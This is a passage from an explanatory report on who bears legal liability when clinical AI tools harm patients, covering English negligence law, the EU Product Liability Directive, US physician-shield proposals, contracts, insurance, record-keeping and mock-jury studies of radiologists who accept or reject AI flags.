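| Responsibility of the hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose, set up or supervised the tool badly | How the hospital tested the tool and connected it to its records |
| Product liability | The software was defective and the defect caused the injury | Why the model gave that answer, and whether a later version would give it too |

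The woman on warfarin might sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The doctor didn't ask about new medicines, and the hospital let the software rely on a list that could be out of date. The developer would say that nothing was wrong with the software, because its dose was sensible for the record it received. The woman's lawyers would reply that any maker of dosing software should expect incomplete medicine lists, and that a safe program would have included a prompt to check for new medicines.

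### Proving what caused the injury

A patient who proves that somebody made a mistake can still lose on causation. In England, the patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm, meaning a chance above 50%. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a late diagnosis cut a man's estimated chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. This rule is especially hard on patients harmed by omissions, since a missed test or diagnosis often lowers the chance of recovery without clearly deciding the outcome. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

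Suppose a doctor carelessly gives a language model only half of a patient's history and gets bad advice. The patient has to show what the model would have advised if given the full history. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that this may be hard to replicate, but the taskforce expects that experts can sometimes fill such gaps by experiment. If an expert submitted the full history 100 times and 80 replies included the right warning, the patient could argue that the doctor would probably have seen it after giving the full history. She would also have to show that the doctor would have acted on the warning. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the expert may be testing a different one from the one the doctor used.

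A claim that the developer was negligent raises another problem, because even the developer may not know why the model failed. The taskforce thinks courts will look at the data the developer used and how it tested the outputs. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the failure, which is one reason patients would prefer a claim that doesn't depend on fault.

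A claim may also involve many defendants. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* lists data providers, software developers, AI developers, integration specialists and suppliers, as well as the doctor and hospital. In the warfarin case, the walk-in clinic whose note never arrived could be another. Each can argue that the injury was someone else's fault.

Courts can sometimes make it easier for a patient to prove a claim. When a defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove, an English court can view the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. When the damage had several causes, a court may also accept that negligence materially contributed to it. In rare cases where science can't establish the cause, proof that negligence materially increased the risk may be enough. The taskforce thinks courts could extend that exception to opaque AI, but patients can't rely on that happening.

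If several defendants are liable for the same injury, English law generally lets the patient recover the full amount from any of them, and the defendants divide it among themselves afterwards. Some American states limit each defendant to its own share. Suppose damages are $1 million and the court finds a bankrupt developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. The patient can collect the full $1 million from the hospital under the English rule, but only $400,000 in those states.

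### When a doctor follows or rejects advice

A court should judge a doctor's decision by what the doctor knew, or should have known, when making it, but everyone in the courtroom also knows what happened to the patient. The doctor's legal risk depends on both whether they followed the AI's suggestion and whether the suggestion later proved right.

The most obvious danger is following wrong advice. Doctors risk being found negligent if they don't understand the tool or don't properly oversee its output. In the invented apixaban case, a doctor who approved the full dose without checking the label's criteria would have a weak defence. The defence is much stronger when few competent colleagues would have noticed the error. If relying on the tool was reasonable, Clyde & Co expect the doctor to argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to claim against the developer instead.

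A doctor could therefore cite a low catch rate, such as the one in the African deployment, as evidence that competent people miss these errors. A patient suing the developer could also cite it, as evidence that the company should not have relied on doctors to catch them. However, a common mistake can still be negligent if it has no logical defence.

Once AI is part of normal practice, relying on a well-tested tool for a routine question may be as acceptable as relying on a laboratory result. Doctors don't rerun every blood test, but they should notice if the sample came from the wrong patient. Their duty with AI might likewise narrow to checking that the inputs are correct and that the tool was designed for patients like theirs.

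Negligence is harder to judge when a doctor rejects a correct suggestion. At present, the suggestion doesn't set the standard of care. If responsible doctors would also have rejected it, the rejection isn't negligent, even if the patient dies. But if the record shows that the doctor dismissed a correct warning, it is difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

This risk could grow as the tools improve. For example, the taskforce says a radiologist may be negligent if they have no logical reason for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. A doctor who uses such a system and then ignores its result for no reason is unlikely to be in a better legal position. But a tool that is right more often than doctors will still be wrong about some patients, and a doctor who has information the tool lacks may have an excellent reason to disagree with it.

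A doctor who follows correct advice usually won't be liable if the patient suffers side effects, because side effects from correct treatment aren't negligence. The doctor is at more risk when the advice is correct but unusual. If the software recommends a dose well outside normal practice and the patient has a complication, the doctor needs other doctors to say the dose was reasonable, and today they may not. That support should be easier to get if professional guidance comes to accept the tool's methods.

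When a doctor rejects wrong advice, as they should, the patient has a claim only if what the doctor did instead was negligent and caused harm. But as doctors reject AI advice less often, a patient with a bad outcome may blame the rejection, and the doctor may have to explain why the software was wrong. Researchers have used mock juries to study how people judge doctors in these situations, but experiments cannot settle what the legal standard will be.

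### Few decided cases

Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts, and no court in England, the EU or the United States appears to have decided whether a clinician was negligent in following a language model's suggestion. Lawyers therefore predict outcomes mostly by analogy with older cases about drugs, devices and human advisers.

The closest American decision came in an Alabama wrongful-death case over older software that screened for heart abnormalities (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The decision is a warning to patients, but it doesn't settle how courts elsewhere will treat newer AI.

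Raine v OpenAI, which is pending in California, could help establish what the maker of a general chatbot owes its users. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide say OpenAI should have had better protections for vulnerable people. The company says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to crisis resources. No clinician reviewed what the chatbot told him, so even a clear ruling would not settle how responsibility is divided when a doctor has reviewed the advice.

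There may have been more injuries than the few cases indicate, because clinical negligence claims can take years to arise and a patient may not know that AI was involved. Legislators have been slow too. A World Health Organization survey of its European region, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, found that only four countries had standards for who is responsible when an AI system makes an error.

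### The "liability sink" argument in England

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, wants Parliament to act on AI liability before cases arise. Its June 2026 paper *Closing the AI liability gap* argues that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in software they didn't design and may not understand. They could face a claim for rejecting the software's advice when it was good or for following it when it was bad.

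One of the paper's two imaginary cases resembles the warfarin example. A GP follows an AI system's recommendation to raise a 69-year-old woman's dose after a recent stomach upset, and a week later she needs surgery and intensive care for a bleed. In the other, AI finds nothing on a chest X-ray, which reassures a radiologist, who reports no significant abnormality. Six months later, doctors find lung cancer that has spread to the patient's bones. Medical Protection accepts that the clinicians have some responsibility in both cases but wants the developers to share it.

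Developers may avoid strict liability because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, was written mainly for physical goods. Standalone software probably falls outside it, though this isn't completely settled. Clyde & Co suggest that a chatbot may not count as a product, while an X-ray machine with built-in AI might. The same fault could therefore lead to different claims depending on whether the software was part of a machine. Medical Protection wants a law that treats AI systems as products, which it says would also encourage developers to make them safer.

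The taskforce, by contrast, concludes that existing English law can deal with most AI harms. Phillips (2026), replying to Medical Protection in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, uses the taskforce's earlier draft to argue that negligence is usefully flexible, because a court can look at everyone involved and blame both a hospital that introduced a tool carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. Strict liability for the manufacturer could miss the hospital's part. But Phillips concedes that without decided cases, nobody can predict what standard doctors, hospitals and developers will have to meet.

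Medical Protection's fear that a doctor will be "wholly liable" is partly overstated. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a doctor or trust that pays a patient can claim a contribution from a developer that is also liable. State schemes also pay most negligence damages from NHS work, including work by GPs since 2019, so the GP in the warfarin case would probably not pay the patient personally. The doctor could still face years of litigation and a complaint to the regulator, and private doctors need their own cover. The argument about incentives is also a good one, because if suing the developer requires proof of carelessness inside an opaque system, many claimants will sue the hospital instead, and the developer will have less reason to prevent further injuries.

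A white paper backed by Medical Protection recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. This might make responsibility clearer, but it could leave patients worse off. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw one recommendation made better choices than those who saw only options to avoid.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on October 8, 2026, proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. For cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes an unusual compromise in which the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with 50% of the claim as the starting point for damages, or try to disprove it. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the commission expects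 to publish its recommendations in late 2027. The government will decide whether to legislate only after that.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has already chosen strict liability for software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software supplied through the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which could have left products launched that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones.

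Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that whether the old or new rules apply depends on when the product reached the market. A patient injured in 2028 by a program launched in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the old rules. An update that substantially changes the program's purpose or risks would probably bring it under the new rules, but lawyers are likely to argue about which updates qualify.

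A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, how it interacts with other products and any ability it has to keep learning. Considering foreseeable use would help the woman on warfarin, because it is easy to foresee that dosing software will receive incomplete records. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

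The directive still requires the patient to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but it makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any injury typical of such a defect.

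Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must presume it. This helps patients in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more likely than not. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by showing that the patient bled for another reason.

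Developers also can't escape liability by showing that a fault came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. They may have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A company might try this defence after a language model fails in a strange way, but it would be weak for an error that ordinary testing would have revealed.

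A doctor's failure to check the output doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. A licence can't exclude the developer's liability to the patient either, which makes a defence like the one in Alabama much harder. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative. She can still sue the doctor or hospital for negligence under national law. A hospital that builds its own tool could count as the manufacturer.

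National governments must write the directive into their own law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany published its act on October 27, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties too, such as software suppliers. Ireland had published no draft law by December 4. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country does so, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Medical Protection expects the new rules to apply in Northern Ireland from December 9 as well, so a patient in Belfast could soon have a stronger claim than one in London.

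### Who should pay in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts differ on whether software alone is a product. Developers may also argue that they only had to warn the doctor, who then decided what was right for the patient. Federal law blocks many claims about the design of a device with full premarket approval. Developers usually don't get this protection through the more common 510(k) route.

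On October 13, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. On October 29 the AMA followed it with an issue brief giving physicians, developers and health organisations distinct duties. In the brief, the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

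Becker's Hospital Review describes a separate framework that divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers are responsible for the design, the data, their performance claims and telling customers about updates. Health systems are responsible for choosing the tool, testing it locally, fitting it into the work and training people. Clinicians are responsible for using it appropriately, checking it in proportion to the risk and recording why they relied on it or overrode it. Under this framework, all three would probably share the blame in the case of the woman on warfarin, because the developer could have added a prompt, the hospital could have tested what happens when a note is late, and the doctor could have asked.

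The AMA went further on November 9, adopting a policy that calls for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The AMA wants organisations that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

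A hospital may require a physician to use a tool that works from incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check them. Making that physician pay for a resulting injury would punish someone who couldn't have prevented it.

The case against a broad shield starts with the patient, who usually has no say in whether the doctor uses AI. If she can't sue the doctor, she depends on a developer that may be bankrupt or in another country, a danger that Phillips raises in the British debate. Compulsory insurance would reduce that danger, but only if it covered this kind of claim and the limit were high enough.

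Protecting doctors who reject AI advice could widen the gap in liability. Suppose a sound tool correctly warns that a patient is having a stroke, and the doctor dismisses the warning without examining her. The developer isn't liable, because the tool worked. If a law also protected the doctor, the patient might have nobody to sue. A narrower law could say that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, but still judge the doctor's care by the ordinary standard. Doctors could then reasonably disagree with a tool and still be liable for carelessness, such as failing to examine the patient.

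Some physicians also think responsibility should stay with them. A speaker on an earlier AMA panel said physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also called for developers to disclose more, according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. Every party has an interest in someone else bearing the cost. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the tools perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

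### Contracts and insurance

Contracts allocate much of that cost before anyone is injured. *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports Medical Protection's complaint that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. A contract may also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A hospital that gives one may have to reimburse the developer for a claim about the developer's own software. The AMA's October brief targets such clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

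Suppose an English trust pays a patient £500,000 for harm caused by a faulty AI tool, and its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fee of £40,000. If the cap is valid, the trust bears the other £460,000. If the developer had agreed to indemnify the trust for defects, the trust could recover the whole sum, provided the developer could pay. Clyde & Co therefore advise hospitals to negotiate strong indemnities when they buy AI. A large trust may manage this, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the tool.

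The new EU directive doesn't fully solve this problem. Medical Protection says the directive stops manufacturers from using contracts with healthcare organisations to dilute their responsibility. But the ban protects the injured person, so a developer that has paid a patient may still be able to recover the money from a hospital that agreed to indemnify it.

Insurance may also have gaps. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from decisions made with AI. A clinic could discover only after an injury that its insurer disputes the claim. Doctors have particular reason to ask whether they are covered when using chatbots their employer hasn't approved. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI liability in June 2026, according to Pulse.

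### Records that make a decision possible to reconstruct

Good records may decide a case about an AI suggestion, because asking a language model the same question again doesn't prove what the doctor saw. Becker's Hospital Review recommends keeping the model's version, its output, any sign of uncertainty and a time-stamped trail, with a short reason for each override. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they typed, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it.

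| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The patient data or prompt the software received | Was the advice wrong, or was the information incomplete? |
| The full output, including any stated uncertainty | What did the software recommend or leave out? |
| The version and settings | Can an expert test the same product? |
| What appeared on the screen, and when | Did the doctor have a chance to see the warning? |
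| The doctor's action and reason | Was the decision reasonable at the time? |

After the infant's death at Penda Health, nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen AI Consult's warnings. A record of only the model's output could have made it look as though the clinician had ignored good advice.

A doctor can give a reason in a short note, such as "Rejected higher warfarin dose, antibiotic started yesterday, repeat INR in three days". This would let the next doctor or a court understand the decision. If the doctor accepts the dose, a note that the patient reported no new medicines is far more useful than a ticked box marked "reviewed". A missing record can also hurt the defendant's case. The taskforce suggests that English courts may treat a patient's evidence generously if a developer failed to log inputs or a professional failed to record whether they judged an output reliable.

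Hospitals also have to keep the records long enough for patients to use them in a claim. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Under the new directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and normally up to ten years in all. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose most of the evidence before many patients had spoken to a lawyer.

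Software can log versions, inputs and outputs automatically, but doctors need time to write down their reasons. Where staff override hundreds of thousands of alerts a year, requiring them to explain each override would mostly produce meaningless clicks. Hospitals would get better evidence by asking for a reason only when a suggestion, or the decision to reject it, could seriously harm the patient.

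## Does fear of blame make doctors check better or worse?

Fear of being sued can change what doctors do even when lawsuits are rare. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, reports seeing almost no lawsuits about AI so far. But a doctor who disagrees with the software can still imagine having to explain why to a jury. Researchers have tested how jurors might react, at least when a radiologist misses something the AI found.

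### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. For 652 of them, the case was a missed brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer and the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

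| Role of the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors learn that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist misses the abnormality in every row. Compared with no AI, a correct AI flag raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI also missed the abnormality, that share was not significantly lower than with no AI.

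In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes. Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI flag makes this even harder, because the radiologist had a warning at the time.

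Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient, especially in the brain-bleed case. The changes in the cancer case were small enough to be due to chance, with roughly 136 people per version. The leniency is slightly odd, because if half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged patient has about an even chance of a bleed before the radiologist looks, which is a strong reason to look carefully. Jurors may have taken in only that the tool was often wrong. A hospital that knows its tool's error rates may find them useful in court, but the study tested only one rate of false flags. If just 5% of flags had been wrong, telling the jury might have hurt the radiologist's defense.

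### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor orders a CT scan before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible damage.

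In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after the AI has flagged it. In the other, the radiologist reads it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 people given the first version, 106 (75%) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the second, a difference of about 22 points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment without AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for contradicting the AI.

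According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is hard to accept, because the radiologist who did a single reading overruled the AI. Jurors more likely thought that one look was too little after the AI had flagged the scan. The experiment can't show whether they cared about the independent first reading or just the number of readings, so two readings after the flag might have impressed them just as much.

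The patient suffers the same injury in both versions, so the results show how to reduce blame but not how to find more bleeds. Bernstein and colleagues expect an independent first reading to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias, but they didn't test this. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, people who first recorded their own answers still abandoned correct ones as the AI got worse.

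A second reading also takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice must weigh that time against its legal risk. The extra time could be modest if radiologists looked again only when the AI disagreed with them. But some hospitals use AI flags to decide which scans to read first, so the radiologist may know about the flag before starting.

### From one juror's answer to a verdict

Participants in these experiments answered alone, after reading a short description. Real jurors get more detail, hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could make the effect of an AI flag smaller or larger.

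Jury discussion might well widen the 17-point difference between individuals. Suppose a court chose 12 jurors at random from people like those in the first study. In an initial vote on the brain-bleed case, a majority would side with the patient in about 56% of juries if there had been no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had flagged the bleed. If juries usually ended up agreeing with their initial majority, the difference between verdicts would be 36 points.

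Most real claims never reach a verdict, because the patient drops the claim or the two sides settle. Jurors' attitudes still matter, since lawyers negotiate with a possible trial in mind. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an average payment of $344,197 in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025. It also reports that 71.3% of radiology claims involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The experiments therefore cover a typical claim against a radiologist, but they reveal much less about a claim against a family doctor who ignored advice on a warfarin dose.

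Lawsuits may not stay scarce. In Cook County, Illinois, according to Berlin's figures, the first ultrasound lawsuit came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first CT lawsuit after eight years and the first MRI lawsuit after four.

### How blame moves the treatment threshold

If missing a disease is 19 times as bad for the patient as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A doctor deciding whether to ignore an AI's flag on a scan may also fear a lawsuit and a damaged reputation if the flag proves right. If that prospect feels as bad as another 20 false alarms, the doctor sees a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%, and the doctor orders follow-up tests for more healthy patients.

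If 1,000 flagged patients each still have a 4% chance of disease after the radiologist has read the scan, testing them all would help 40 patients, for a total gain of 760 units. But it would harm the 960 healthy patients by one unit each, leaving the group 200 units worse off. Ordering every test would still seem sensible to the doctor, who would avoid 40 misses that feel like a loss of 1,560 units.

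This is defensive medicine, care a doctor provides mainly to avoid blame. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports Bernstein's concern that defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients anxious. A false AI finding can frighten a patient even if the doctor ignores it. In ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*, Jacob Sosna of the Israeli hospital Hadassah describes a woman who went home after a brain scan and saw in the hospital's online portal that AI had detected an aneurysm. She couldn't reach anyone by phone, so she rushed to another hospital's emergency department, where she learned that the finding was false.

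The private cost of 20 is invented, and AI may add less than that, because more than half of the mock jurors blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed even when there was no AI. If a doctor already feared a cost of 20 for any miss, the threshold was 2.5% before the hospital bought the software. If that fear grew in proportion to the jurors' votes, from 56.3% to 72.9%, the cost would rise to about 26 and the threshold would fall only to about 2.2%. The number of flags may have a larger effect, since each one gives the doctor another warning to accept or reject. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them.

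Fear of blame can also make doctors too reluctant to follow AI advice. Suppose the software recommends a treatment, and the doctor fears blame as bad as 20 units of harm if the patient turns out to be healthy. The doctor then counts that error as 21 units instead of 1, so the threshold for treating rises to 21/(21 + 19), or 52.5%. The doctor would not treat a patient with a 50% chance of disease, although treatment does more good than harm at any chance above 5%.

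This reluctance should be strongest when the advice is unusual. Anderson warns that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation that departs from the current standard of care can be at legal risk. Jurors may be more forgiving, however. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected standard or nonstandard advice from AI. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow nonstandard advice are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think.

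If the doctor fears both kinds of blame equally, the threshold still rises. Adding 20 units to each error moves it from 5% to 21/(21 + 39), or 35%, because the errors now seem much more alike to the doctor than they are for the patient. The threshold stays at 5% only if the doctor fears blame for a miss 19 times as much as blame for a false alarm. Damages come closer to that ratio because they depend on the injury, and a patient who had one unneeded scan has little to sue for. But the worry and lost time of a lawsuit or complaint may be much the same for both errors.

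The American Medical Association wants protection for doctors who decline AI advice. This would reduce the extra blame they risk by ignoring an AI flag, but the older fear of missing a disease would presumably remain.

### Real checks or ritual sign-off?

The best argument for holding doctors liable is that they spend the time on a check, while the patient suffers most of the harm if they skip it and miss a mistake. In the earlier example about when to check, cutting the harm of a mistake to a tenth raised the break-even error rate from 0.84% to about 8%. If the tool was wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who felt only a tenth of the patient's harm would therefore skip checks that patients needed. Liability can correct this by making the doctor feel more of the harm.

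But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give the doctor any more time. Mark McNabola, a malpractice lawyer, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that staff shortages and pressure for profit don't always leave clinicians enough time to check AI suggestions carefully. A rushed doctor may just click "reviewed" without checking properly. The result on double reading could also encourage cursory checks. If two recorded readings help in court, hospitals may require two log entries, and a doctor could make the second after only a quick glance.

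Time spent on an image is also a poor measure of how well somebody checked it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists using AI spent slightly less time on cases with false AI marks than radiologists working without it (54 seconds compared with 56). The researchers considered this a more superficial review, but specificity in these cases was higher with AI (39% compared with 21%).

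*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* argues that if AI becomes part of the standard of care, the risk of being sued for ignoring it could also pressure physicians to defer to it against their own judgement.

Liability might also make doctors avoid useful tools. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes mathematical models by Tinglong Dai, who studies how doctors decide whether to use AI. The models predicted that doctors would use AI less when they are unsure what to do. That would be a bad outcome, since advice is often most valuable in uncertain cases, but it is a prediction, not an observation of doctors at work.

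The mock-jury results are a weaker reason to avoid AI than they first appear, because a radiologist who takes AI flags seriously will have fewer missed bleeds to defend. Suppose a radiologist would miss 100 brain bleeds without AI, and each miss leads to a claim that one of the mock jurors decides. The radiologist would lose about 56 claims. If an AI tool flagged 60 of those bleeds and the radiologist accepted 40 of the flags, the radiologist would still miss 20 flagged bleeds and 40 unflagged ones, and would lose about 35 claims. A radiologist who rejected all 60 flags would lose about 64, because the jurors penalize ignoring a flag. Accepting 11 flags would be enough to lose fewer claims than without the tool.

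### What doctors do with flags

Surveys show that many doctors worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites one in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists reported stress from fear of a lawsuit. That worry doesn't seem to have made radiologists trust AI flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool for brain bleeds. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

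Many of the mock jurors took a disagreement between the AI and the radiologist as evidence against the radiologist, whereas these radiologists mostly took it as a reason to doubt the AI. They had some grounds for doubt, as only 18.5% thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. About a third felt that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. These are opinions, though, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag may still recommend another scan to be safe.

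*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured behaviour more directly, by having nine readers assess 20 scans for brain aneurysms with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

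Nothing in the reported design exposed these readers to a lawsuit, so false flags can probably cause unnecessary suspicion without any fear of blame. If a hospital orders more follow-up scans after buying an AI tool, it can't assume that defensive medicine is the reason, because some of its doctors may believe the false flags.

In a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers and two colleagues argue that the present arrangement puts too much of a burden on doctors. Bettelheim quotes them as saying that people see human operators as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found a similar view in interviews. Patients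 wanted an identifiable human to make the decision, and physicians accepted that they were accountable even though they didn't fully control how the AI worked.

Myers and his co-authors expect this pressure to increase burnout and errors, but their article doesn't measure either. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they want health organisations to give doctors checklists for judging AI advice, track what happens to patients, and tell doctors where the tools do well or badly. They also recommend practice on simulated cases.

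A doctor may be willing to check AI suggestions and still not know which ones to doubt. Liability alone can't solve that problem, but these proposals address it. For example, a radiology department could review the AI flags its radiologists rejected every few months and show them the ones that proved right. The review should probably cover patterns across many cases, because in the experiments on rare targets, people were more likely to miss them when they learned the right answer after every case.
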